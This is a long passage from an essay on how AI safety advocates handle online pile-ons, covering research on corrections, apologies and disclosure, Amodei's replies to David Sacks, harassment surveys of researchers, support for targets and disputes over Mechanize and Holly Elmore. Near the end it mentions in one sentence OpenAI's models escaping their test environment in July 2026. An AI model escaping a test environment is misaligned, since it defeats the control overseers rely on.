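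The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of effective altruism, gives the movement more credit for engaging with criticism. In *Getting it right*, he counts at least 115 forum posts that discuss his work. He also mentions a $120,000 contest in 2022 for criticism of the movement's leading views, and a $225,000 contest that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023 for challenges to its own views on AI. He discloses that funders close to the movement have paid for his blog and research. His continued criticism suggests that money doesn't reliably buy agreement, though a donor who pays for criticism wants something different from one who hopes for a favourable verdict.

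Kalish and Thorstad could both be right. A prize contest attracts polite essays from people who want to be useful, so it is weak evidence of how the movement treats a hostile stranger who has one good point. AI safety advocates had to deal with a great many hostile strangers in September 2026.

### When a reply spreads the attack

A public reply also tells people about the attack. Quoting a critic on X shows the critic's words to the replier's followers, many of whom had never seen them. The musician in Marwick's study worried about this when large accounts reposted her criticism of a restaurant.

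In a made-up example, suppose Dana's reply would reach 8,000 people who saw the attack and restore 3 points of trust in each, on a 100-point scale. It would also reach 40,000 people who hadn't seen the attack, and each would trust her 0.5 points less after learning that someone had accused her of something.

| Newcomers who see the reply | Points regained | Points lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
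| 40,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 gained |
| 48,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | No change |
| 60,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 lost |

The reply is worthwhile if it reaches fewer than six newcomers for each person who had already seen the attack, because the gain for each person who had seen it is six times the loss for each newcomer. This result depends heavily on guesses. If the reply restores only 2 points instead of 3, the small gain in the top row becomes a loss of 4,000.

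An angry reply may reach too many people. If each moral-emotional word really causes about 12% more sharing, and the number of newcomers grows in proportion, two such words would raise Dana's newcomers from 40,000 to about 50,000 and turn her gain into a loss.

Where she replies matters even more. Suppose she replies underneath the original attack, where her readers will be 5,000 people who had already seen it and only 2,000 who hadn't. She regains 15,000 points and loses 1,000, for a net gain of 14,000. That is more than three times her previous gain, from an audience about a seventh of the size.

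This calculation applies only to false or misleading claims. If Dana really did count eleven accidents twice, she should tell everyone who might have used the chart, including people who would otherwise never have found out, even if they trust her less afterward. Otherwise she could use the calculation to justify hiding any mistake that hadn't spread yet.

METR had less reason to worry that a reply would bring the charge to new readers, because it was already spreading. Two days after Bass's post, Gunther Eagleman cited the *New York Post* on X and called METR a "far-left Effective Altruism outfit" whose staff included Amodei's old housemate. A few days later the Foundation for Freedom Online added that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. METR can ignore the remark about borders, which has nothing to do with whether its tests work. It should answer the claim about the housemate,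 even though it sounds like gossip, because the claim is checkable and concerns a relationship between an evaluator and the person it evaluates. METR should say whether the claim is true and, if so, who stays out of which reviews as a result.

METR's website is a good place for these answers. Most people who look up METR's funding have probably already heard criticism of it, so the page would introduce the criticism to few people, and Painter can send it to any senator who asks. METR should write the page itself, because people would be more suspicious if Anthropic vouched for METR's independence. Good Ventures should answer questions about its own shares.

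Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR would have to pay the firm, so a determined critic could accuse the accountants of a conflict of interest too. But most people would probably trust a firm that reviews conflicts for a living, and has other clients to lose, more than they would trust METR's description of itself.

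## Writing the reply

Once Dana has chosen which claims to answer, she has to decide how to answer them. She can correct a claim, concede it, apologise, disclose something new, hit back or make a joke, and many good replies do more than one of these.

| Kind of reply | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The claim is false and a record shows it | It denies more than the record shows |
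| Concession | The critic is right about something | It concedes a small point to avoid the big one |
| Apology | Your mistake misled or hurt somebody | It says "sorry if", or it covers an opinion you still hold |
| Disclosure | You know an awkward fact that nobody has published yet | It leaves out the worst part, which comes out later |
| Counterattack | The critic has done something wrong that you can document | It changes the subject |
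| Humour | The charge is absurd and the joke contains the answer | It mocks people who asked a fair question |

Researchers have tested most of these, but on vaccines, racist posts and crooked politicians, not on AI.

### Correcting a false claim

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt in Germany tested corrections in six online experiments with 1,773 people. Participants heard or read a debate with a science denier, who argued against vaccination in five experiments and against action on climate change in the other. In some versions of the debate no one replied to the denier, and in others an advocate for science did.

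In one debate, the denier said nobody should have to take a vaccine that wasn't 100% safe. The advocate could answer with facts about the vaccine's safety, or expose the technique by explaining that the denier was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin. Some participants got both answers.

The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Giving the facts reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and the damage to their intention to act by 0.33. Exposing the denier's technique reduced each by 0.31, which is enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile. Doing both had no clear added benefit, so Dana needn't put every argument she has into one reply. Her reply may not undo all the damage, because in most of the experiments the debate left people less favourable to vaccination even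 when the advocate took part.

These experiments showed no sign that correcting a hostile audience makes it hold its views more firmly, which is a common worry. Replies seemed to help most among US conservatives, whom the denier had swayed more than liberals, though that comparison was exploratory.

A pile-on is a harder setting than the experiments, where everyone assigned a reply got it straight after the attack. Most people who see an amplifier's post will never see Dana's answer. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so the benefit may fade. And the advocate in the experiments could appeal to a scientific consensus, but Dana can't when she says that AI could kill everyone. The results apply best to narrow factual questions, such as whether she published her data.

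Exposing a technique can backfire on an advocate who also uses it. If a critic says no rule is justified until somebody proves that AI will cause a catastrophe, Dana can point out that such proof is impossible. But an advocate who says nobody may train a model until it is provably safe is also demanding impossible proof.

### Answering hostile people

Corrections are mainly for the audience, and attackers are harder to change. In an experiment described by the University of Zurich, Dominik Hangartner's team randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic content to receive either no reply or replies that appealed to empathy, made a joke or warned of consequences.

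Appeals to empathy led users to delete more of their hateful posts (by 0.2 standard deviations) and write fewer new ones over the next four weeks (by 0.1). Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the second effect as about a third fewer hateful posts. A drop of 0.1 standard deviations can be that large if users differ a lot in how many hateful posts they write. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

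Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, followed this up with an experiment on 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies only expressed disapproval. Others asked the sender to imagine being in the minority's position, passed on a minority member's experience, or compared the minority's experience with the sender's own experience of being attacked online. Of the senders who got no reply, 5.1% deleted the tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who got a reply about the minority's perspective, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Disapproval alone had no clear effect.

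The researchers also read the senders' 418 answers to the replies. Only 13 were apologetic, while in 180 the sender doubled down or attacked the person who had replied. Onlookers were a little more responsive. Tweets that got a perspective reply averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 for tweets that got none, though this result was borderline once the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

At the same rate, Dana would have to answer all 3,000 of her critics to get about 108 extra deletions. She would probably do worse, because she would be defending herself, while the people who replied in the experiment were strangers defending someone else. Most of the tweets in the experiment were also obscure, and deleting a post with thousands of likes is much more humbling for an amplifier.

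She would do better to write one calm reply for undecided readers. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extreme groups were present. The study was observational, so the pattern may partly reflect people posting calmly in discussions that would have stayed calm anyway.

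The evidence on jokes is therefore mixed, and a lot may depend on what people learn from the joke. When Tyler Johnston was asked whether Elon Musk funded him, he replied "man I wish", which works because someone who reads nothing else learns that the answer is no. A joke about how stupid the question was would have left people wondering whether Musk did fund him.

Hitting back tends to change the subject. When Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic in October 2025, he also criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", as Nolan reports. The quarrel that followed was about politics, and Hoffman told Sacks that he obviously hadn't read the post. This didn't help anyone decide whether Anthropic's favoured rules hurt start-ups. Encode's complaint about OpenAI's subpoena was a better counterattack, because it was only about OpenAI's conduct and people could read the subpoena.

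### When an apology helps

*Does apologizing work?* (2019) showed people one of two versions of a real controversy, in which a public figure either apologised or stood firm. Reading that Senator Rand Paul had apologised for his comments on civil rights did not affect whether people would vote for him. Women and liberals who read that the economist Larry Summers had apologised for his comments about women in science were more likely to say he should have faced consequences than those who read that he had stood firm.

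*Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) found a more hopeful result. Across three studies, 297 people read stories in which someone powerful, such as a politician or chief executive, said or did something prejudiced to a person of lower status. In the first study, an apology improved ratings of the response by 0.65 standard deviations, and a concrete act of repair by 0.97. An apology added less when the offender also made repairs. Only repair made the original harm seem less serious, and that effect was small.

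These results are compatible, since people can think an apology was well done and still want the person punished. The offences also differed, because Paul and Summers had expressed opinions, while the offenders in the stories had clearly wronged somebody. Some people may treat an apology for an opinion as a confession that it was as bad as the critics said. If that explains the different results, Dana should apologise for counting eleven accidents twice but not for thinking that AI is dangerous.

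Dana should also fix the chart and address the apology to the people who relied on her numbers. Each of the stories had a victim, but most of the 3,000 people replying to her have lost nothing.

An apology makes the next mistake more damaging. VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?*, which describes an experiment with a company's emails to customers, concludes that apologies work on average, but only because they sometimes hurt whoever makes them. One way they can do so is by implying a promise to meet a higher standard. If Dana's next chart has duplicates too, she may wish she had corrected the first one without apologizing.

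### Disclosing bad news first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals a damaging fact about themselves before anybody else does. Earlier studies found that people think better of someone who does this than of someone exposed by a third party. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) examines what else the confession should include.

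In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he had come forward, or how his team had found the donation. He returned the money in every version. When the researchers combined this with five similar experiments, people trusted confessors who gave either explanation more than those who only confessed, but didn't see them as more expert.

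Disclosure may help AI safety groups less than this suggests. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosure worked when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, and critics of AI safety constantly tell people that its warnings are public relations. The kind of bad news may matter too. In an experiment with consumers, disclosing first helped a brand with a moral failing but not one with a faulty product. Dana's duplicates are closer to a faulty product than to a moral failing such as a hidden payment.

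The main difficulty is timing. By the time 3,000 people are discussing who pays Dana, she can only confirm it. She would have got more credit for naming her funder under the chart when she published it. Similarly, if a public relations firm really was booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, he could have said so in the first week, and Pirate Wires would have had nothing to reveal.

### Dario Amodei's answer to David Sacks

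On 21 October 2025, a week after Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long reply. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) never names Sacks, but covers most of what he and his allies had been saying.

| Charge against Anthropic | What Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| It hurts start-ups | SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption |
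| It wants a patchwork of state laws | It prefers a federal standard but can't wait for Congress |
| It is a foe of the administration | It has a $200 million defence agreement and praised Trump's AI plan |
| It hires from one party | It has hired Republicans and Democrats, and former Trump officials advise it |
| Its AI is politically biased | A conservative think tank found its main model less biased than most competitors' |
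| It spreads fear to capture regulators | Nothing direct |

His answer about start-ups is the strongest because anyone can look up the exemption. He then weakened it by arguing that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since they are among its most important customers. A company can welcome start-ups that buy its models and still want fewer start-ups training competing models. The answer about bias is decent, although the think tank had tested an older model and the evidence on the newest models came from Anthropic.

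Leaving out the last charge was a mistake because, according to Albergotti, the core of the attack was that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic". Amodei wrote that Anthropic speaks honestly about risks, but a dishonest company would write that too. His statement included better evidence, which was that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That is some reason to think it will lose money for a principle, but Amodei used it only to show that the company was tough on China. He also didn't mention his "feudal warlord" remark, which was the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic was a foe.

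The reception was lukewarm. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) observed that Anthropic's positions hadn't changed, but said the public argument was pressuring it to do damage control. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* was harsher, saying that Amodei "grovels to Trump" and never explained why he needed to say such obvious things. It described the exemption and the bias studies as more substantive. Anthropic's reply didn't answer many of the AI industry's fiercest critics, who, as 404 Media pointed out, are no friends of Sacks but would agree with him that Anthropic's warnings are self-serving.

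The statement didn't settle the dispute. In December, Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was meeting officials to repair strained relations. In February, Ma (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Sacks was still complaining that the company had hired Biden officials.

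The February break was over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its AI, so better writing in October probably wouldn't have prevented it. But Amodei had used Anthropic's good relations with the administration as evidence and, unlike the $500 million exemption, the administration could take those away.

Amodei wrote a better reply in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on the *All-In* podcast. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that this time Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture directly. He wrote that whether regulation favours big companies depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and help smaller ones. He also conceded that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, which he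 called by far the most accurate criticism of them and "totally on us". The concession was real, but it was easy to make because Baker and Sacks had been complaining about other things.

Amodei left one claim unanswered. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", but Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed it himself. Amodei knows best what he said, so he should have been the one to deny it.

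Sacks also argued that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and would handicap the United States against China. These substantive criticisms are much more useful than another claim about Amodei's motives, but one exchange isn't enough evidence that Amodei's more direct reply prompted them.

### A poor reply and a better one

Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what a good response to criticism looks like, and invited people to vote on the answers. Some wanted a full written reply to good criticism, and others wanted everyone to ignore critics and get on with their work. In the most detailed answer, one person advised rebutting false premises, rejecting bad reasoning and acknowledging *every* valid point. They also suggested using the critic's own words, because outsiders think jargon hides something. They advised against complaining about the critics,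 since remarks like "these bullies just won't stop" make a movement look weak.

This is one person's opinion, but most of it fits the experiments. The same person also said that a movement wanting a public relations firm should hire one instead of discussing it in public. That is worse advice, because a movement that hires one quietly risks the kind of accusation Coxon faced.

Suppose a large account now posts this about Dana: "Doomer clown. Her chart counts eleven accidents twice, and she deleted the spreadsheet so nobody could check." The duplicates are real, but the spreadsheet has been online the whole time. Here is a poor reply:

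> This attack contains an alarming number of errors. Minor deduplication artefacts don't affect the conclusion, and I have never deleted anything. I'm sorry if anyone was confused, but it may be worth asking who is paying these accounts.

And here is a better one:

> You're right that I counted eleven accidents twice, and I'm sorry. Two databases gave different dates for them and I didn't notice. This year's total is 85, not 96, so the rise from last year's 64 is about a third, not a half. I've corrected the chart and checked the other entries for the same problem. The spreadsheet has been online since the day I published the chart and is linked underneath it.

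The second reply makes these changes:

- **It starts with the true claim.** The first reply opens by complaining about errors, although half of what the critic said was right.
- **It uses the critic's words.** "Counted eleven accidents twice" means the same as "deduplication artefacts", and everybody understands it.
- **It says what the mistake changes.** The first reply claims that the duplicates don't matter, but they turned a rise of a third into a rise of a half. If Dana hides this, someone else will work it out.
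- **It apologises without an "if".** "Sorry if anyone was confused" suggests that the readers were at fault. The better apology also comes with a repair and an explanation of how the mistake happened.
- **It denies only what is false.** "I have never deleted anything" is a much bigger claim than Dana needs, and one old deleted post would disprove it. The link settles the actual question. Mentioning where the spreadsheet is, without repeating the accusation, also avoids spreading it to people who hadn't heard it.
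- **It leaves out the critic's funding.** Dana has no evidence that anyone paid for the attack.
- **It ignores "clown".** No record could settle that one.

Dana should post this only if she has checked the other entries. The critic may well respond "so she admits it", which is true, and she doesn't need to answer it.

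## Supporting the people under attack

Even after Dana gives a good reply and corrects the chart, people may still write to her private address and ring her employer at night, and somebody has to help her deal with it. There is good evidence that this kind of attention harms people, but much less evidence about which kinds of help work.

### How many researchers face attacks

Estimates of harassment vary widely. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) describes a *Nature* survey of scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. *The price of speaking out* (Oksanen, 2026) covers staff at five Finnish universities, and *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany* (Blümel and Brandt, 2026) uses a nationwide sample. *Death threats, phone tapping and stalking* covers British academics who do public engagement.

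| Who took part | Answers | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in 20 countries who had spoken about COVID-19 (2021) | 321 | 15% had received death threats, and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence |
| University staff in Finland (2020) | 2,492, about half of those invited | 30% had experienced online harassment over their work in the past six months |
| Researchers in Germany (2023–24) | 2,621, about 5% of those invited | Under 3% reported death threats or physical violence |
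| British academics who do public engagement | 85 | 74% had experienced online harm from sharing their research |

The figures vary partly because the surveys asked about different kinds of abuse, and many more people get insults than death threats. But the first and third surveys both asked about death threats, and their figures differ by a factor of five or more. One reason is that everyone in *Nature*'s survey had spoken about a subject that was making people furious at the time. Another is that respondents chose to answer an email from *Nature* or a science media centre, and people with a bad experience to report are more likely to do that.

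Self-selection can greatly inflate a figure. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 scientists got the email and 96 of them (4.8%) had received a death threat. If half of those 96 answered, and one in seven of the other 1,904 did, 48 of the 320 responses would come from people who had received death threats. The survey's rate would be 15%, about three times the true one.

A high response rate limits how much the people who don't answer a survey could change its result. In Finland, if none of the people who ignored the survey had experienced harassment, the true rate among everyone invited would be 15%, and if all of them had, it would be 65%. The same calculation for severe attacks in Germany gives a range from about 0.15% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. Inviting people at random doesn't help much if 95% of them don't answer.

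The Finnish figure is therefore the most reliable of the four. Finnish academics who appeared in the media every month or posted on social media every week were about twice as likely to be targets as less active colleagues. Many AI safety advocates do both, so their rate may well be above 30%, but this is a guess because nobody seems to have published a survey of them.

### What it does to them and their work

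More than 40% of the scientists in *Nature*'s survey reported emotional or psychological distress and 30% thought their reputation had suffered, according to Times Higher Education. Finnish victims were more distressed than their peers, trusted other people less and felt less supported at work. They may have discovered how little support they had when they were harassed, or unsupportive workplaces may produce more harassment. About 18% of the Finnish perpetrators came from the victim's own work community, and their victims had more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

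Several of the harassed researchers interviewed for the study *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* cried during the interview. Some had hidden the worst of the harassment from their families and colleagues because they felt they had chosen a controversial subject and had no right to sympathy. Others felt guilty about the office staff who had to listen to the voicemails. Parents said that fear for their children kept them from doing some of their work.

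People also lose time and give up subjects. One interviewee left a team that studied the forum 4chan, even though the team's paper was among the interviewee's most cited. A woman who had many research ideas about her own harassment wrote about other things, because she knew what would happen if she published them. The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse*, by the journalist who investigated the abuse for *Nature*, reports that some scientists deleted their accounts or refused interviews. So many wouldn't discuss the origin of the COVID-19 virus that science media organisations couldn't hold their usual briefings on it.

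Some scientists keep speaking publicly after being attacked. In *Nature*'s survey, 85% said their experiences with the media were always or mostly positive, though those who faced the most abuse were also the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to speak again. Elephant in the Lab's *When scientists are targeted* reports that many scientists responded to attacks by engaging more with the public. But these studies probably understate how many people stop speaking out because of attacks, since they mostly reach people who are still working. One professor in the interview study had seen excellent students quit their doctorates over harassment, and a survey of university staff wouldn't include them.

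### What AI safety advocates have described

First-hand accounts from AI safety advocates are scarce, and the best known aren't really about pile-ons. Helen Toner complained about a lawyer's warning and Nathan Calvin about a subpoena. Both were confident enough to go public, so we can't learn much from their accounts about people who weren't.

In the most personal account, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a campaigner for a pause in AI development describes "a lot of emotional damage" from effective altruists, who had been "kind of my extended family". The post says they stayed away from the campaigner's protests and then dismissed the protests for being small. The disapproval went both ways, since the post also accuses them of complicity in the greatest risk of our time. Disapproval isn't harassment, and people are allowed to think a protest is a bad idea. But if hostility from colleagues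 hurts more than hostility from strangers, as the Finnish results suggest, a movement that only looks out for abuse from accelerationists will miss some of the people who need help.

Advocates also have less help. Most published guides are for universities, which have security guards, lawyers and an IT department. Encode had three full-time employees when OpenAI's subpoena arrived. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, so he had no employer when people started going through his personal life.

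Outside organisations can fill part of the gap. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) can put AI researchers in touch with lawyers who will check a publication for defamation without charge. National Academies' *Resources for researchers and scholars under threat in the United States* lists Expert Voices Together, which gives researchers one-to-one support in a crisis. These services are for researchers, and someone who organises protests may not qualify, so advocacy groups should ask before they need them. Small groups could also share a lawyer and a trained support person, since they are unlikely all to need them in the same week. (September 2026 was an exception.)

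### Before an attack

The most detailed guide is *Guidance for research organisations supporting researchers facing online harassment* (2025), from New Zealand's Science Media Centre. It recommends taking contact details and office locations off public web pages, creating a form for reporting harassment and choosing one person to coordinate help. Inside Higher Ed describes a similar American toolkit, which recommends a standing team from IT, communications and other departments.

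Dana should also search for herself online and remove what she can, as a digital safety specialist quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health suggests. She won't be able to remove everything. One person in the interview study bought a flat and received hate mail there a week later, because somebody had looked up the property records. PEN America's *What To Do If You've Been Doxed Or Placed On A Watchlist* recommends asking the phone company to lock her number, so that nobody can move it to another phone and use it to get into her accounts.

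Her group should decide in advance who will speak for it. It's much harder to settle that while a reporter is on the phone.

### During the attack

Dana should hand over her inbox to a colleague she trusts. The colleague saves each abusive message with its date, platform and username before blocking the sender, because blocking first can destroy the evidence. The colleague also checks whether anyone else is at risk, such as a co-author or a relative.

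None of the guides has much on messages that make valid criticisms. Some people in the interview study got long, bigoted emails that also contained a few valid criticisms of their methods. A colleague who deletes everything nasty will delete those criticisms too, so it would be better to sort the messages into threats, abuse and corrections. The threats go to whoever handles security and, if they are serious, to the police. The abuse goes into a folder that Dana never has to open. The colleague rewrites the corrections without the insults and passes them on, so "Doomer clown, you counted eleven accidents twice" becomes "Several people say eleven accidents appear twice."

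Her group shouldn't wait for her to complain. Only about 16% of the Finnish victims told a supervisor and 3% told the police, so an employer who relies on complaints will miss most cases. Of those threatened with violence, 56% thought the threat wasn't serious enough for the police. They may have been right about most of these threats, but someone who has just read 3,000 hostile messages will find it hard to judge, so a colleague should assess the threats with her.

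In companion advice, the Science Media Centre (2025) warns that a fragmented response can add to the stress. If the lawyer, the IT department and the press officer each ring Dana to ask what happened, she will have to explain it three times.

### Afterwards

The Science Media Centre recommends leave, regular check-ins and a review of what went wrong. It also says promotion committees should take account of the work people lost. Employers should ask for the target's opinion in the review but not leave the whole review to them. Several people in the interview study had to help write their university's harassment policy or test its new software, and all of them were women.

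### Which steps have evidence behind them

Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues (2026) say in *Scholars Under Attack* that there is too little evidence on whether institutional support works. Most of the standard advice is therefore expert opinion, and the best evidence for the rest comes from 17 interviews.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Backing from the employer and colleagues | Interviews: people who had it were more optimistic and kept working on contentious subjects |
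| Not reading or answering abuse | Interviews: many called this the most effective strategy |
| Having a colleague read the messages | Expert advice, though it makes the previous step possible |
| Removing private details | Expert advice, and public records limit what it can do |
| One person to coordinate help | Expert advice, which fits interviewees' complaints about disorganised employers |
| Reporting posts to the platform | Interviews: slow and discouraging, and some harassers boasted when a report failed |
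| Reporting threats to the police | Expert advice, with little data because so few victims do it |
| Leave and later check-ins | Expert advice |

Even the first row is uncertain, because people with supportive employers may also have had milder attacks. This uncertainty matters little for cheap steps, such as keeping your home address off your website, which clearly makes it harder to find. It matters more for expensive steps, such as software that monitors social media for abuse, so a group with little money should take the cheap steps first.

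### Mistakes that make it worse

The easiest mistake is to leave a junior person to answer alone because their name is on the work. In the German survey, junior researchers faced about as many attacks as professors, but the attacks hurt them more and left them more uncertain. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, suggests publishing together so that attackers are less likely to single anyone out, but this doesn't always work. One woman in the interview study had written a paper with several men and was the only author seriously harassed. A senior colleague can draw some of the attacks away from a junior author by giving the interviews, but should ask them first, since missing out on publicity can also hurt a career.

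Another mistake is to treat the target as the problem. Library Freedom Project's *Advice for Institutions and Advocates* (2025) lists this among the common failures, along with telling people to ignore the abuse and work harder. In the interview study, a university press office asked a professor to respond to "these very serious charges", which had come from the conspiracy site Infowars. An employer who thinks this way will want a quick apology to stop the calls. But if Dana apologises before anyone has checked the chart, she may admit to a mistake she didn't make, or fail to address one she did.

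Employers who panic may distance themselves from the target before they know the facts. A statement that an employee "doesn't represent our values" is hard to take back if the accusation turns out to be false. Colleagues' silence can hurt almost as much. One professor who had received rape threats told an interviewer she was still enraged at senior academics who had seen what was happening and said nothing in public.

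Vouching for her too early is the same mistake in the other direction. The Science Media Centre suggests public statements that reaffirm a researcher's expertise, which would have looked silly when the eleven duplicates turned up. Dana's employer could instead write:

> We've seen the criticism of Dana's chart. We're checking the figures with her and will publish what we find by Thursday. People have also been ringing our staff at night and sending threats, and that has to stop whatever we find.

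This commits the employer to protecting Dana without claiming that she is right. If the employer's interests and hers differ, she should also have her own lawyer. Lauren Kurtz, who runs a legal defence fund for climate scientists, said in Nature's *Harassed?* that she doubts good guidelines will stop researchers from needing a lawyer "when things get dire".

Finally, supporters often call all of the criticism harassment. Academic definitions can encourage this. Fähnrich and colleagues want to separate hostility from legitimate criticism, but their definition of hostility includes *unintentionally* undermining a scientist's credibility, which anyone who points out the duplicates does. If Dana's employer announces that she is the victim of a "harassment campaign", the people who wrote politely about the eleven accidents will reasonably conclude that it considers them harassers. The employer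 should specifically condemn the phone calls and the threats, and thank the people who found the mistake.

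## Restraining one's own side

Dana's supporters may go after the account that called her a clown. If a few thousand of them do, its owner will go through what she did, even if most of what they write is true. Critics have accused AI safety advocates and effective altruists of such pile-ons, and these accusations are worth examining as carefully as accusations against the critics.

### The founders of Mechanize

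Epoch AI is a research group that measures and forecasts progress in AI. In April 2025 three of its staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models to do people's jobs. Its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". Epoch had taken money from donors who worry about AI and raised funds on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some effective altruists therefore felt their movement had paid to train people who would now speed up AI.

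Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Another critic wrote that he had taken AI safety money and was "allegedly" using the results to do the opposite of what the donors wanted.

Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it didn't plan to make "meaningful" use of anything he had built in earlier jobs. He also thought it absurd that working for an organisation should bind you to its donors' opinions forever.

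"Traitor" was a poor description of Barnett, who had argued in public against slowing AI for more than two years and had never joined the cause he was accused of betraying. "Sellout" means someone who gives up their principles for gain, but Barnett says faster AI will be good for the world, so he was acting on his principles. Anyone can check both labels against his old posts.

The case against the founders improved as the critics corrected one another. One pointed out that Epoch's donors had paid it to understand AI trends, not to slow AI down, and the original accuser crossed out the mistaken claim and rewrote it. Another proposed a temporary duty instead of a lifelong one, like the rules that stop officials from going straight to work for companies they dealt with in government. A lawyer who trains at an environmental charity and then leaves for a timber company would annoy most people,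 even without breaking a promise. This critic would still have cleared Barnett on the known facts.

The best argument was about trust. A forecasting group needs staff who disagree about the danger of AI, because a group of believers will produce biased forecasts. But if the sceptics leave and use what they learned to start companies that speed AI up, donors will want the group to hire only believers. This is a reasonable worry, and it doesn't depend on anyone having misused a dataset. But calling departing sceptics traitors also keeps sceptics out, because few will join a group if they expect that treatment when they leave.

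One critic noticed that the word "meaningful" made Barnett's denial ambiguous and asked what he meant. Barnett objected that people were treating a baseless accusation as credible and called this "cult-like", though he soon conceded that the term may have "generated more heat than light". The critic replied that many effective altruists had trusted OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried too easily, which was a reason to be less trusting now. Barnett was right that accusers should bring evidence, but his denial was vague enough to invite more questions, and a list of what Mechanize would and wouldn't reuse would have ended the matter.

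In November the founders answered their critics on the main issue with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet we invented contraception, so AI may also end up with goals its makers didn't intend. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust a genome, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network, which gives developers much finer control. They also expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so people can find and fix problems along the way.

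They call the book's method "more theology than science", which will annoy its readers, but they explain that they mean its predictions are untestable. One reader objected that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so their absence now proves little. This is a much better argument to have than one about loyalty, and events can inform it, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026.

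### Shaming people who join AI companies

Elmore has since made public criticism of named people a regular tactic. Shapira interviewed her about it in 2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, and found himself on her list of targets. She had also called Joe Carlsmith a sellout. Carlsmith, a philosopher, published a long essay about his decision to move from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Elmore says that the essay gave every reason not to go, and that people then congratulated him for going.

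Her case is stronger than the word "sellout" suggests. If you think a company may kill everyone, it is odd to stay friendly with people who join it. Carlsmith was well liked, so his move made others more comfortable about working there. Arguments alone hadn't stopped anybody from joining, and she thinks he went partly because he knew nobody would punish him.

Disapproval is a normal way to enforce a moral rule, and Elmore is entitled to express it. But she also claims to know Carlsmith's motive, saying that Anthropic was too exciting to resist, and no record can show whether she is right. Her criticism of Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its AI model, Claude, has a similar problem. Elmore asks why one company should choose the values of something that may become enormously powerful. That is an excellent question, and the answer doesn't depend on Askell's personality,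 but Elmore also calls her egocentric and a bad person. People who like Askell can then defend her without answering the question.

Shapira, who agrees with Elmore about most things, suggested that new recruits could set conditions, such as permission to say publicly that somebody should stop their employer. This is a better kind of pressure because it gives people something specific to do, and everyone can see whether they did it. Elmore doubted that conditions would hold because, in her view, Anthropic had already dropped safety commitments. Readers can check this criticism of Anthropic's conduct by comparing its old policies with the new ones.

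### The water figure in Karen Hao's book

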